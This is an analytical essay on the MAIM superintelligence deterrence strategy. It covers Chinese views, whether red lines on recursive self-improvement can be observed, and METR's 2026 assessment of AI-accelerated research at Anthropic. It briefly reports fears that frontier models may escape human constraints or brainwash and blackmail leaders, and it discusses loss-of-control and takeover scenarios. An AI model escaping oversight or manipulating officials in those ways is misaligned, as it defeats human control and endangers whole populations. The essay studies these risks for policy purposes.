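Cooperation advocates would get a delay of uncertain length and, perhaps, inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that fear of sabotage would lead governments toward enforceable agreements. In return, cooperation advocates would have to accept that appeals to governments and companies won't produce restraint by themselves. Hendrycks told Frazier that AI companies put more than 90% of their effort into securing the next round of funding, and that public pressure might at best get them to spend another 1% of their budgets on safety. He thought activists should press their governments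 instead. Cooperation advocates would also have to support preparing cyberattacks on data centers. Mowshowitz thought every item on the paper's list of manageable technical tasks was obviously a good idea except this one.

Hawks could get their half of the bargain before cooperation advocates got theirs. Washington can tighten export controls, build chip plants, buy drones and develop cyberweapons on its own, starting now. Inspections need China's agreement, and the ban on a solo recursion requires no concession from hawks until a lab is ready to attempt one. An administration could therefore adopt everything hawks like, say it was following *Superintelligence Strategy*, and never carry out the measures cooperation advocates wanted. Cooperation advocates have no comparable way to get their measures adopted first.

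### Presentation and reception

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented all this as a national security strategy rather than as a settlement between two groups of people worried about AI. They did put themselves in the middle, consistently recommending the medium option where they compare policies by how much control each involves. But they mainly meant their strategy as an alternative to the proposal for an American Manhattan Project. Hendrycks told Frazier that such a project had been the leading strategy among national security people who took AI seriously, and that it looked weaker now that China had nearly caught up. He expected AI to become a much bigger political issue within months and wanted officials to have another plan "lying around" when it did.

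The proposal's emphasis changed with its audience. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time op-ed for the general public, Hendrycks and Schmidt described MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. They wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's superintelligence project would "provoke retaliation". They acknowledged that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would not stand by while an American monopoly approached, but they did not mention leaving American data centers exposed, moving them away from cities or admitting inspectors, so a hawk could read the op-ed without learning what the United States would have to concede. The Center for AI Safety also presented superintelligence as a matter of national security in its AI safety newsletter, but it warned that losing control would endanger every state, and it listed openness about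 AI infrastructure and data centers away from cities among the conditions for a stable standoff.

Early readers also stressed different parts of the paper. Nolan's Fortune article, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), presented it mainly as a warning that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire. In *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the recommendations the "boldest, smartest, and most implementable" plan anyone had offered for protecting the country as AI advances. The fund is the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's own center, so its endorsement is weak evidence of what other cooperation advocates thought. Still, Krovi gave ensuring American leadership as one reason to act, as a hawk would.

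Hendrycks reported that national security officials interested in AI had received the proposal well, while others dismissed AI as hype. He had spent the previous week talking to people in Washington, including at the Eisenhower building, where many White House staff work. He thought Congress was generally further behind than the White House. These were one author's impressions two weeks after publication, and officials can be polite about a plan they don't intend to adopt.

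Mowshowitz thought MAIM was the only really new part of the package. He thought essentially everyone could support competitiveness, at least in principle, and that its main controversial item was making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. Nonproliferation was more disputed but had broad support, and the United States already restricted chip exports. He thought MAIM would be hard to carry out even if the governments involved supported it, and harder with the American administration then in office, but he wanted to keep the option available. If he was right about the other two parts, many people in both camps supported them before the paper appeared, so agreement on them is weak evidence that the camps had compromised.

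### A lab six months ahead

Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and believes it can automate its research safely. Its engineers have tested their methods and want to begin a recursion. Schmidt used a similar scenario, with a fast-moving competitor about six months behind the United States, in a speech that Fortune (2025) reported in June.

Under MAIM, the lab should not begin, even if its engineers are right about safety. In Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt imagined the roles reversed and expected the United States to threaten sabotage even if Beijing could control its project. China would reason the same way about the American lab. Good evidence of safety might make matters worse, because Washington could use a superintelligence that the lab can control. Chinese officials would worry less about disaster and more about domination.

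Under MAIM, a hawk would have to want the US government to hold the lab back. The lab could keep using AI to assist human-directed research and keep selling better products than its competitors. Meanwhile, American agencies would prepare to stop a Chinese lab from starting a recursion when it reached the same point. This is a lot to ask, because by waiting the lab gives up the much larger lead that a recursion could bring, and after six months China may have the same opportunity. A hawk should accept only if the United States can by then detect and disrupt a Chinese recursion. For a hawk who thinks Beijing is bluffing, the only reason to accept is the risk of losing control, which the lab believes it has dealt with.

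MAIM asks American cooperation advocates to hope that a foreign government can credibly threaten an American company, and that the company's security is too weak to keep that government's spies out. Many would much rather have American law stop the company. MAIM does not rule that out, but the government would have to act in time, and officials may not know how close the company is to superintelligence. Hendrycks described to Frazier a meeting in the White House Situation Room at which officials learn of a big new Chinese project but don't know how far American companies have got, because nobody requires the companies to tell them. He thought China might know more about American companies' progress than the US government did. Both camps should therefore want the companies to report their plans to the US government, a modest reform that doesn't depend on China's cooperation.

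Hawks and cooperation advocates would still disagree about what the lab should eventually be allowed to do. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a slow, supervised recursion later, so a cooperation advocate who thinks nobody should build superintelligence gets only a postponement. A hawk who trusts the lab may ask why it has to wait. Mowshowitz raised the same difficulty when he observed that good answers to the problem of controlling a recursion would be a reason to go ahead rather than to pursue MAIM.

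If the lab has those answers, the remaining obstacle is China's fear of domination. Hendrycks suggested that states might tolerate a project with "clear benefit sharing". The lab could proceed sooner if Washington offered China a guaranteed share of the benefits and some power to supervise the work. China hawks would have to give up much of the six-month lead to get the recursion, and cooperation advocates would have to let it begin.

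## Would a state fear a rival's superintelligence enough to act?

MAIM can deter only if governments fear a rival's superintelligence enough to act against it. If Chinese leaders thought an American superintelligence would mainly produce better software, they would have no reason to risk a war over it, and an American lab with a six-month lead could begin recursive self-improvement without interference. In his December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney tried to estimate how likely this fear is and what would follow from it.

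### Delaney's estimate

Delaney gets his figure of about 25% by multiplying his probabilities for China fearing it would be left almost powerless (70%), sabotage (60%) and the United States yielding (60%). By "almost powerless" he means that the Communist Party no longer rules or that China is no longer a great power.

Under Delaney's definitions, sabotage already includes a delay of at least six months, so the chance that the standoff slows AI development by that much is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. He describes his 25% result as this chance, but it is the chance that the United States also gives up trying to get superintelligence alone. That leaves a 17% chance that China delays American projects and the United States presses on anyway, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

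The estimate also leaves out the case where deterrence works best, in which the United States expects sabotage and never races, so China has nothing to attack. Delaney acknowledges that the United States might decide not to race if it expected sabotage, or at least not to race visibly.

The table shows how the results change when one figure moves to 50% or 90% and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Sabotage delays the US by six months | The US also backs down |
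|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 42% | 25% |
| Fear at 50% | 30% | 18% |
| Fear at 90% | 54% | 32% |
| Sabotage at 50% | 35% | 21% |
| Sabotage at 90% | 63% | 38% |
| Yielding at 50% | 42% | 21% |
| Yielding at 90% | 42% | 38% |
| All three at 50% | 25% | 13% |
| All three at 90% | 81% | 73% |

Changing any one figure doesn't raise the chance of the whole sequence above 38%. If the three were equal, each would have to be about 79% for the sequence to reach even odds. But the figures probably don't change one at a time. Delaney points out that China will be less willing to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, so anything that made American leaders look more cautious would raise the figures for both sabotage and yielding. If both were 90%, the chance of the whole sequence would be 57%.

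Delaney's figure for fear partly reflects his expectation that China's understanding of AI will grow greatly in the coming years. He also thinks the Chinese establishment may find it hard to take speculation about total dominance seriously. Fear depends on how large a lead could become and whether anything would protect the country that fell behind, while sabotage and yielding raise separate military questions.

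### Why a lead might be frightening

Delaney writes that if a recursion turned a small lead into a large one, the leader could use it to interfere with rivals' AI projects while building an economic, industrial and eventually military lead. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most leading companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Amodei saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talking about doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Company leaders have commercial reasons to talk this way, but a foreign intelligence service can't assume they are wrong.

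Fear would probably be strongest in countries with no hope of catching up. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

The leading state could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use its power against them. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such promises often fail. Two states that both prefer a peaceful bargain may still fight because one of them is about to become much stronger, and nothing will then force it to keep its promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

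Suppose China's position is worth 50 to its leaders today, and an American superintelligence would let the United States reduce that to 10. Sabotage would prevent this but lower the value by 15, to 35. If the United States promised to leave China with 40 and kept its word, China would do better to accept than to attack, and the United States would keep its project. But Chinese leaders know that the United States could break the promise once it had superintelligence and leave them with 10, so they attack to secure 35.

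A binding promise would solve the problem, but one is hard to think of. International pressure and the threat of retaliation help make states keep their promises today, and a decisive strategic advantage would weaken both. Delaney suggests writing the promise into the AI. American developers would require their models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a new AI without the same safeguard. Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would need some way to confirm that the safeguard worked.

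China might keep more than 10 even without a promise. Delaney distinguishes the power to win a conflict from the power to win it with negligible losses. The United States could still lose trade, resources or even cities in a confrontation with China, and American leaders might prefer to use their new power for growth at home. In the example, sabotage stops being worthwhile once Chinese leaders expect to keep more than 35.

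### Nuclear weapons

The commitment problem arises only if power is about to shift, and Fearon doubts that AI would shift it that far. He argues that a nuclear-armed country would remain very dangerous to invade, whatever AI its enemy had. His argument appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, a research organization. Fearon writes about artificial general intelligence, but he uses the term broadly enough to include superintelligence.

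Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun it unless another great power stepped in. Today, America's wealth and its thousands of additional warheads do not make an invasion safe. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

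A superintelligent attacker would need a way around its rival's nuclear weapons, and Fearon considers several. Hacking the command system would fail if the defender kept it disconnected from outside networks. A near-perfect missile defense would not stop small nuclear devices that the defender had already smuggled into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. A surprise attack could destroy every weapon only if an enormous number of things went right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. Greater intelligence would not supply all the missing information, since nobody can predict which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. Delaney similarly argues that a speculative plan to block missile launchers with tiny drones might still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

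Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks that if one existed, nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's five biggest problems. His argument about nuclear deterrence is strong when the threat is conquest but weaker for other ways of bringing down a government. Nuclear weapons do little to stop a foreign power from turning a population against its rulers, and Fearon expects AI to make mass subversion easier. The Chinese Communist Party may worry more about subversion than about an invasion.

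Leaders might also fear a disarming attack even if one is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. If they wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralize their nuclear weapons, they might attack first. Governments would therefore have to accept Fearon's argument for it to help keep the peace.

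### Whether the lead would last

A country that falls behind can build on others' work by studying published research, stealing a model's weights or using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Delaney notes that China has less need to attack if it is confident of catching up quickly, especially if it can still steal models well into an American recursion.

Copying has limits, though. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, and an American lab running a recursion would probably keep its best models to itself. A stolen model also needs chips to run on, and with fewer chips, China would have fewer artificial researchers, even if each was as good as its American counterpart.

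In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment to fear. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. He thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Scientists would still have to check discoveries and factories would have to make the products, so many advantages would take years to matter. He also expects developers to need new approaches beyond today's language models, which would make progress more uneven. If he is right, no single advance would let one country dominate the other, and neither would have a clear reason to strike at any particular time. He would rely on reassurance and resilience instead of threats of sabotage.

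Hendrycks and Khoja had already raised a worry about the gap between states rather than any particular weapon or level of AI. Delaney likewise sees no threshold at which reaching superintelligence a week early would make the United States supreme. Even if both countries progressed gradually, the gap between them could grow, so the worry would remain.

A simple calculation shows how far the American lead might grow. Suppose the United States begins a recursion with a lead of *L* years and then progresses *r* times as fast as before. China reaches the same starting point *L* years later and begins its own recursion at the same speed. By then the United States has made *rL* years of progress, measured at the old pace, and the gap stays at that size. With a six-month lead and the tenfold speedup Hendrycks and colleagues assume, the gap is five years. With a threefold speedup, perhaps closer to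 what Mazarr expects, it is 18 months, which would worry Chinese generals but might not persuade them to risk a war. But if a chip shortage limited China's recursion to half the American speed in the threefold case, the gap would keep growing by 18 months every year.

Mazarr's argument works well against fear of a sudden leap but less well against fear of falling steadily behind. That second fear depends on how close the two countries are in AI and whether China can get enough chips.

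### The gap in 2026

China got closer to the United States in 2026, at least in the models that companies release. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建), concludes that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing and cites several test results. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and first in a test of writing code for websites. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

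These rankings are several months old, and they leave out the systems that companies keep for their own use, which a lab would rely on to automate its research. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so American analysts can examine them closely, while Chinese analysts would need spies to examine an unreleased American model. China could therefore be further behind than the rankings suggest without its leaders knowing.

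China's shortage of computing power is harder to overcome. Yang Jianlei concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, in an essay for the party journal *Hongqi Wengao* that is part of *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (人工智能越强，我们越需要什么, 2026). Foreign companies also dominate the main software frameworks for building AI. Yang worries that Chinese researchers have been better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones.

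Yang also lists China's strengths, including plentiful electricity, a complete industrial base and millions of manufacturers that can use AI. He expects outside pressure to push Chinese developers toward more efficient methods. These strengths should help China spread AI through its economy, but they would help less with a recursion, because electricity is useful only if there are enough chips to use it.

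China's released models are close to the frontier, which may reassure its leaders when the country's chip shortage should worry them. While people direct AI research, China can keep up by copying and by using its chips efficiently. Once AI does the research, the number of chips may determine how much research each country can do. A government that judged its position by model rankings could notice the danger late.

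### Chinese writing on an intelligence explosion

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to these dangers as American ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and that they consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model. Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the possibility of human-level AI seriously.

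China's security services regard AI as a contest between great powers. In an April article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that military uses of AI were becoming a key front in technological rivalry between great powers (MLex, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*, 2026). In a September essay, he called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

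The September essay does not mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). It warns mainly that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. Chen also listed a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Nuclear weapons offer little protection against these threats, so Fearon's argument may not reassure Chen much.

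Two months later *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning. In *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on November 27 in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战, 2026).

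*Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may see the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

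A Chinese government that shared Qing Yuan's view would have reason to fear a fast American recursion, because the result might be uncontrollable. But Qing Yuan describes a cross-border danger that no country can manage alone, and does not connect it with American domination. The article's complaints about unnamed countries concern export controls and exclusive clubs. Its proposed remedies include keeping AI under human control, sharing safety tools and cooperating first on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. The website reprinted these proposals in *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系, 2026). Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown or threaten anyone who refuses one. The article also opposes putting one country's security above another's, which China could cite against an American race and Washington against Chinese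 sabotage.

Some Chinese specialists accept self-improving AI as long as people stay in charge. Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in November 2026 that AI may improve itself but must not approve its own evolution (*How Should We Set Boundaries for AI Agents?*, 如何给智能体划边界？, Guangming Online, 2026). An American lab could satisfy this rule by having a person approve each new model, and still leave China far behind. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a center under China's industry ministry, thinks both those who celebrate new benchmark scores and those who call for a pause are too concerned with how capable AI should become (*What Kind of AGI Do We Need?*, 我们需要什么样的通用人工智能, 2026). Fan would first ask whether people can observe a system, trace its actions and constrain it.

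Chinese companies also discuss automated AI research openly. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they may see recursive self-improvement in the US as a faster version of what their own companies are doing.

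Delaney's 70% estimate for fear therefore looks too high for China in late 2026. It could be reasonable later, when a recursion has visibly begun and China is losing ground.

### Fear that the other side knows about

Published articles don't reveal what Chinese intelligence agencies tell the country's leaders, and a government preparing to sabotage American labs would be unlikely to publish its plans. But China's fear can't deter the United States if it stays secret. The beliefs that Mowshowitz thinks MAIM requires must be common knowledge, which means that each government holds them, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If China is ready to attack but Washington doesn't realize it, American labs will go ahead and China will attack, which is the crisis MAIM is supposed to prevent. Mowshowitz thinks one of the main ways the scheme could fail is that the threat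 is real but nobody believes it.

The history of nuclear proliferation gives Washington some reason to doubt that a rival would act. Mowshowitz observes that states have rarely attacked a rival's weapons program, even when an attack would have made strategic sense. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered using force against China's nuclear program and sounded out Moscow about it, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb the following year. Superintelligence is also harder to define and recognize than a bomb, so leaders who want to avoid a war can more easily tell themselves that the danger is not yet real.

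The comparison is imperfect because a Chinese or North Korean bomb left most American power intact. A government that expected superintelligence to end its independence would have a much stronger reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that ideas about acceptable force change with circumstances, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the superpowers accepted MAD only after both had tested weapons whose effects nobody could doubt. Governments may need similarly clear evidence from a recursion before they treat it as a reason to attack, and by then the rival's lead may already be large.

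## Can rivals define and observe a forbidden line?

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence has to know when to act. It will attack harmless projects if it responds to every sign of progress, but it may act too late if it waits for proof. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal therefore needs a red line that both sides understand and that spies can see a project crossing. Critics doubted from the start that anyone could draw one. Events inside American AI companies in 2026 mostly support the critics, though not on how fast recursive self-improvement would go.

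### Seven conditions for a deterrent threat

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM in April 2025, drew on older work about deterrence, including Mazarr's, to make a checklist. A threat deters an action if:

1. the rival cannot take the action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. it is credibly able to carry out the threat;
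5. it is credibly willing to do so;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain;
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits.

The last four conditions concern the threat and how the rival reacts to it. Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly on the first three.

Applying the first condition requires knowing what the unwanted action is. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter "destabilizing AI projects", a phrase they don't define precisely. An appendix to their paper lists some critical capabilities, including sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks later gave a clearer example on X, an intelligence recursion, which he expected to be visible to other states.

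A line against fully autonomous AI research at least names an activity, but rivals mainly fear the lead that such research would produce. A lab might gain much of that lead while its researchers still approved every experiment, spending a few minutes on each decision that AI systems had prepared. Its research would not be fully autonomous, so its government could truthfully deny running a recursion. If the line also covers mostly automated research, someone has to decide how much automation is too much.

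### Why a recursion is a late place for the line

Abecassis argues that waiting for a recursion to begin means reacting at the last possible moment. Analysts of nuclear proliferation call the move from permitted activity to a finished weapon "breakout", and a long breakout gives other states time to respond. In AI the breakout could be very short. A company may run thousands of AI agents that write ordinary software, which nobody proposes to forbid. It could switch the same agents to designing better AI, using the same chips in the same building, and then use the result to build a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Outsiders would need to notice the change and act on it quickly, and Abecassis doubts that any government could.

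A lab can also approach the line in small steps. Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last, so there may be no clear day when the recursion begins. Abecassis compares this with the salami slicing that worries American planners over Taiwan. Delaney adds that a country could slowly enlarge its data centers and training runs without any single step giving its rival a reason to intervene.

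Moving the line back, from running a recursion to building a model that could run one, creates other difficulties. AI models tend to improve at many things together, so a developer who only wants a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. A line drawn at research ability would forbid much of the commercial progress that MAIM is supposed to allow. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, even in a narrow field such as finding software vulnerabilities. And a model can gain abilities after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. A model that was permitted when inspectors tested it might therefore cross the line months later.

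If the developers can't tell in advance, a foreign government relying on stolen messages and satellite pictures will do worse. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chips or large computing clusters.

### What spies would have to see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focused on monitoring in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks. Arnold likes the idea of MAIM and thinks it could work if its supporters fixed four observation problems.

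Spies may watch the wrong parts of an AI project. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to see, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning more from the same data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that needed much less money and hardware than comparable American models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

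Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. A lab could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival understood what had happened. Each government knows the other fears this, so each may be tempted to strike first. Arnold refers to scenarios in which superintelligence emerges within minutes, hours or days, which would be too fast for a committee of officials to respond.

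AI development is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models and more in allied countries, many with several sites. China probably has the easier task in observing its rival, because American labs guard their secrets poorly and the United States is an open society. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to examine, but their offices are harder to infiltrate and they must assist their government when it asks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted inspections for a future in which development is less centralized. Arnold objects that the inspection tools might not exist until after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

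His last worry is that watching a rival is itself provocative. Both governments would want to hide their best work, and either might spread false information to look less advanced. Such deception would be a rational way to avoid sabotage, but a rival that discovered it would stop believing reassuring evidence, even when the evidence was true.

Of the four, the spread over many sites is probably the least serious for now. A recursion large enough to frighten a great power would need an enormous number of chips, and few companies have that many. Choosing the right things to watch is harder, because a spy can know where a data center is and still not know what its chips are doing.

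### How many alarms would be true

These problems lead to two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm about a harmless project. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A false negative is a failure to notice a real bid for superintelligence, perhaps because spies missed an important new model design.

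Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose an intelligence service investigates 200 suspect projects, 10 of which are real bids, and flags 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. It would catch 9 real bids but also flag 19 harmless projects, so only 9 of its 28 alarms, or about 32%, would be true.

To make 90% of its alarms true while still catching 9 of the 10 real bids, the service could raise only one false alarm among the 190 harmless projects. It could also wait for a second, independent source of the same quality to confirm each alarm. About 81% of confirmed alarms would then be true, but the service would lose time and miss about two real bids instead of one.

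A government might attack even when there is only a 32% chance that a project is a real bid. If it thinks missing a real bid is more than about twice as bad as attacking a harmless project, attacking looks better than waiting, even though about two thirds of its targets would be harmless. Arnold fears this reasoning because a country that misses a bid could lose its independence. An escalation ladder reduces the danger somewhat, because a 32% chance is enough to justify more spying but far too low to justify bombing.

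The same example is more favorable to MAIM from the point of view of the state it is meant to deter. That state has a 90% chance of setting off an alarm if it makes a bid and a 10% chance if it holds back. Holding back still makes sabotage far less likely, so the threat remains conditional, as a deterrent must be. False alarms do harm mainly by starting conflicts that neither government wanted.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would produce such mistakes, with or without MAIM. This is fair, since a frightened government would spy on its rival and consider sabotage even if MAIM had never been proposed. But they have answered Arnold only if MAIM's other measures reduce the mistakes. If the proposal mainly persuaded officials that sabotage was a normal response, they might act on alarms they would otherwise have ignored.

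### The case for a vague line

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The law similarly relies on an imprecise standard when it requires people to behave "reasonably". By contrast, Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which relies on exact rules, particularly fragile, presumably because people can tell how close to an exact rule they can safely go.

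Delaney gives another example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Similarly, American leaders who didn't know when China would start sabotaging their projects might still slow down.

This is a good answer to the condition that a state communicate its line clearly, and it also helps against salami slicing, because a lab can't creep up to a line whose position it doesn't know. It is a much weaker answer to the condition that a state be able to monitor the line. Everyone notices a blackout, and radar can track a jet, so the uncertainty in those cases is about how the other side will respond. A recursion is hidden, and the deterring government may be as unsure as everyone else whether it has happened. The comparison with law has a similar weakness, because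 a court decides afterwards what was reasonable, and no court could settle that question between the United States and China.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. They would not threaten sabotage over "AGI" because the term has too many meanings to shape anyone's expectations. They expect early, mild responses to clarify what a state will tolerate where talks fail to do so. A mild response also carries fairly little risk when the evidence of a violation is doubtful. But if the project was harmless, its owner will learn from the attack that the line lies somewhere in ordinary commercial work, and may conclude that holding back brings no safety.

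Hendrycks and Khoja take Abecassis to be worried about a recursion that lasts days to weeks, and they respond by citing projections of months to years. If a recursion did turn out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, they think that inspections and other forms of openness could support an earlier one, though states would first have to agree to the inspections. Delaney sees some room for MAIM between a recursion so fast that China won't notice it in time and one so slow that the United States may never get a dominant lead. A recursion that takes months or years could fall within that range.

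### Automated research in 2026

The best evidence on whether anyone can observe such a line comes from Anthropic, which tried to define its own. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. This threshold is far short of a recursion, but it measures the same thing at an earlier stage.

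In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it below a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A foreign analyst who read only the public version could not have known how close Anthropic was to a doubling.

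METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where it examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, including performance data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

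At the low end of that range almost nothing has happened, and at the high end Anthropic is well past its own threshold. A spy might see more than the public did, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but that evidence wouldn't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that even with Anthropic cooperating, researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

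In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. If a company and its invited auditors can't agree on whether a line has been crossed, Beijing and Washington probably won't either.

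Public information would have led a foreign government towards the mistaken conclusion that AI progress was not accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Specialists outside the company had also expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

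Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress involves a much larger change in how people work. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of it, and only they sped up, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that and labor count equally, and the supply of computing power doesn't change, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12.

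These rough figures suggest that a lab can multiply its researchers' output about tenfold while people remain in charge. A line drawn at fully autonomous research would permit all of this, and would also let the gap between rivals widen somewhat. If the pace of research doubled, a six-month lead would amount to a year of progress at the old pace.

Larger speedups should be easier to recognize. If METR's methods were off by the same proportion at the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues assume, its estimates would run from about 5 to 15, and even the lowest would show an obvious speedup. A state must therefore choose between an early line, whose crossing is hard to detect, and a late one, whose crossing is clear but leaves little time.

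How little time governments would have to act is still in dispute. The acceleration at Anthropic built up over about a year, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation better than the fear of a recursion that finishes in days. If superintelligence took a year to arrive, as Hendrycks imagined, an 11-week investigation would use up about a fifth of that time. But Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year of November 2026, starting from a point where people still direct the research. A government that waited for full autonomy before acting would have only the last part of that year.

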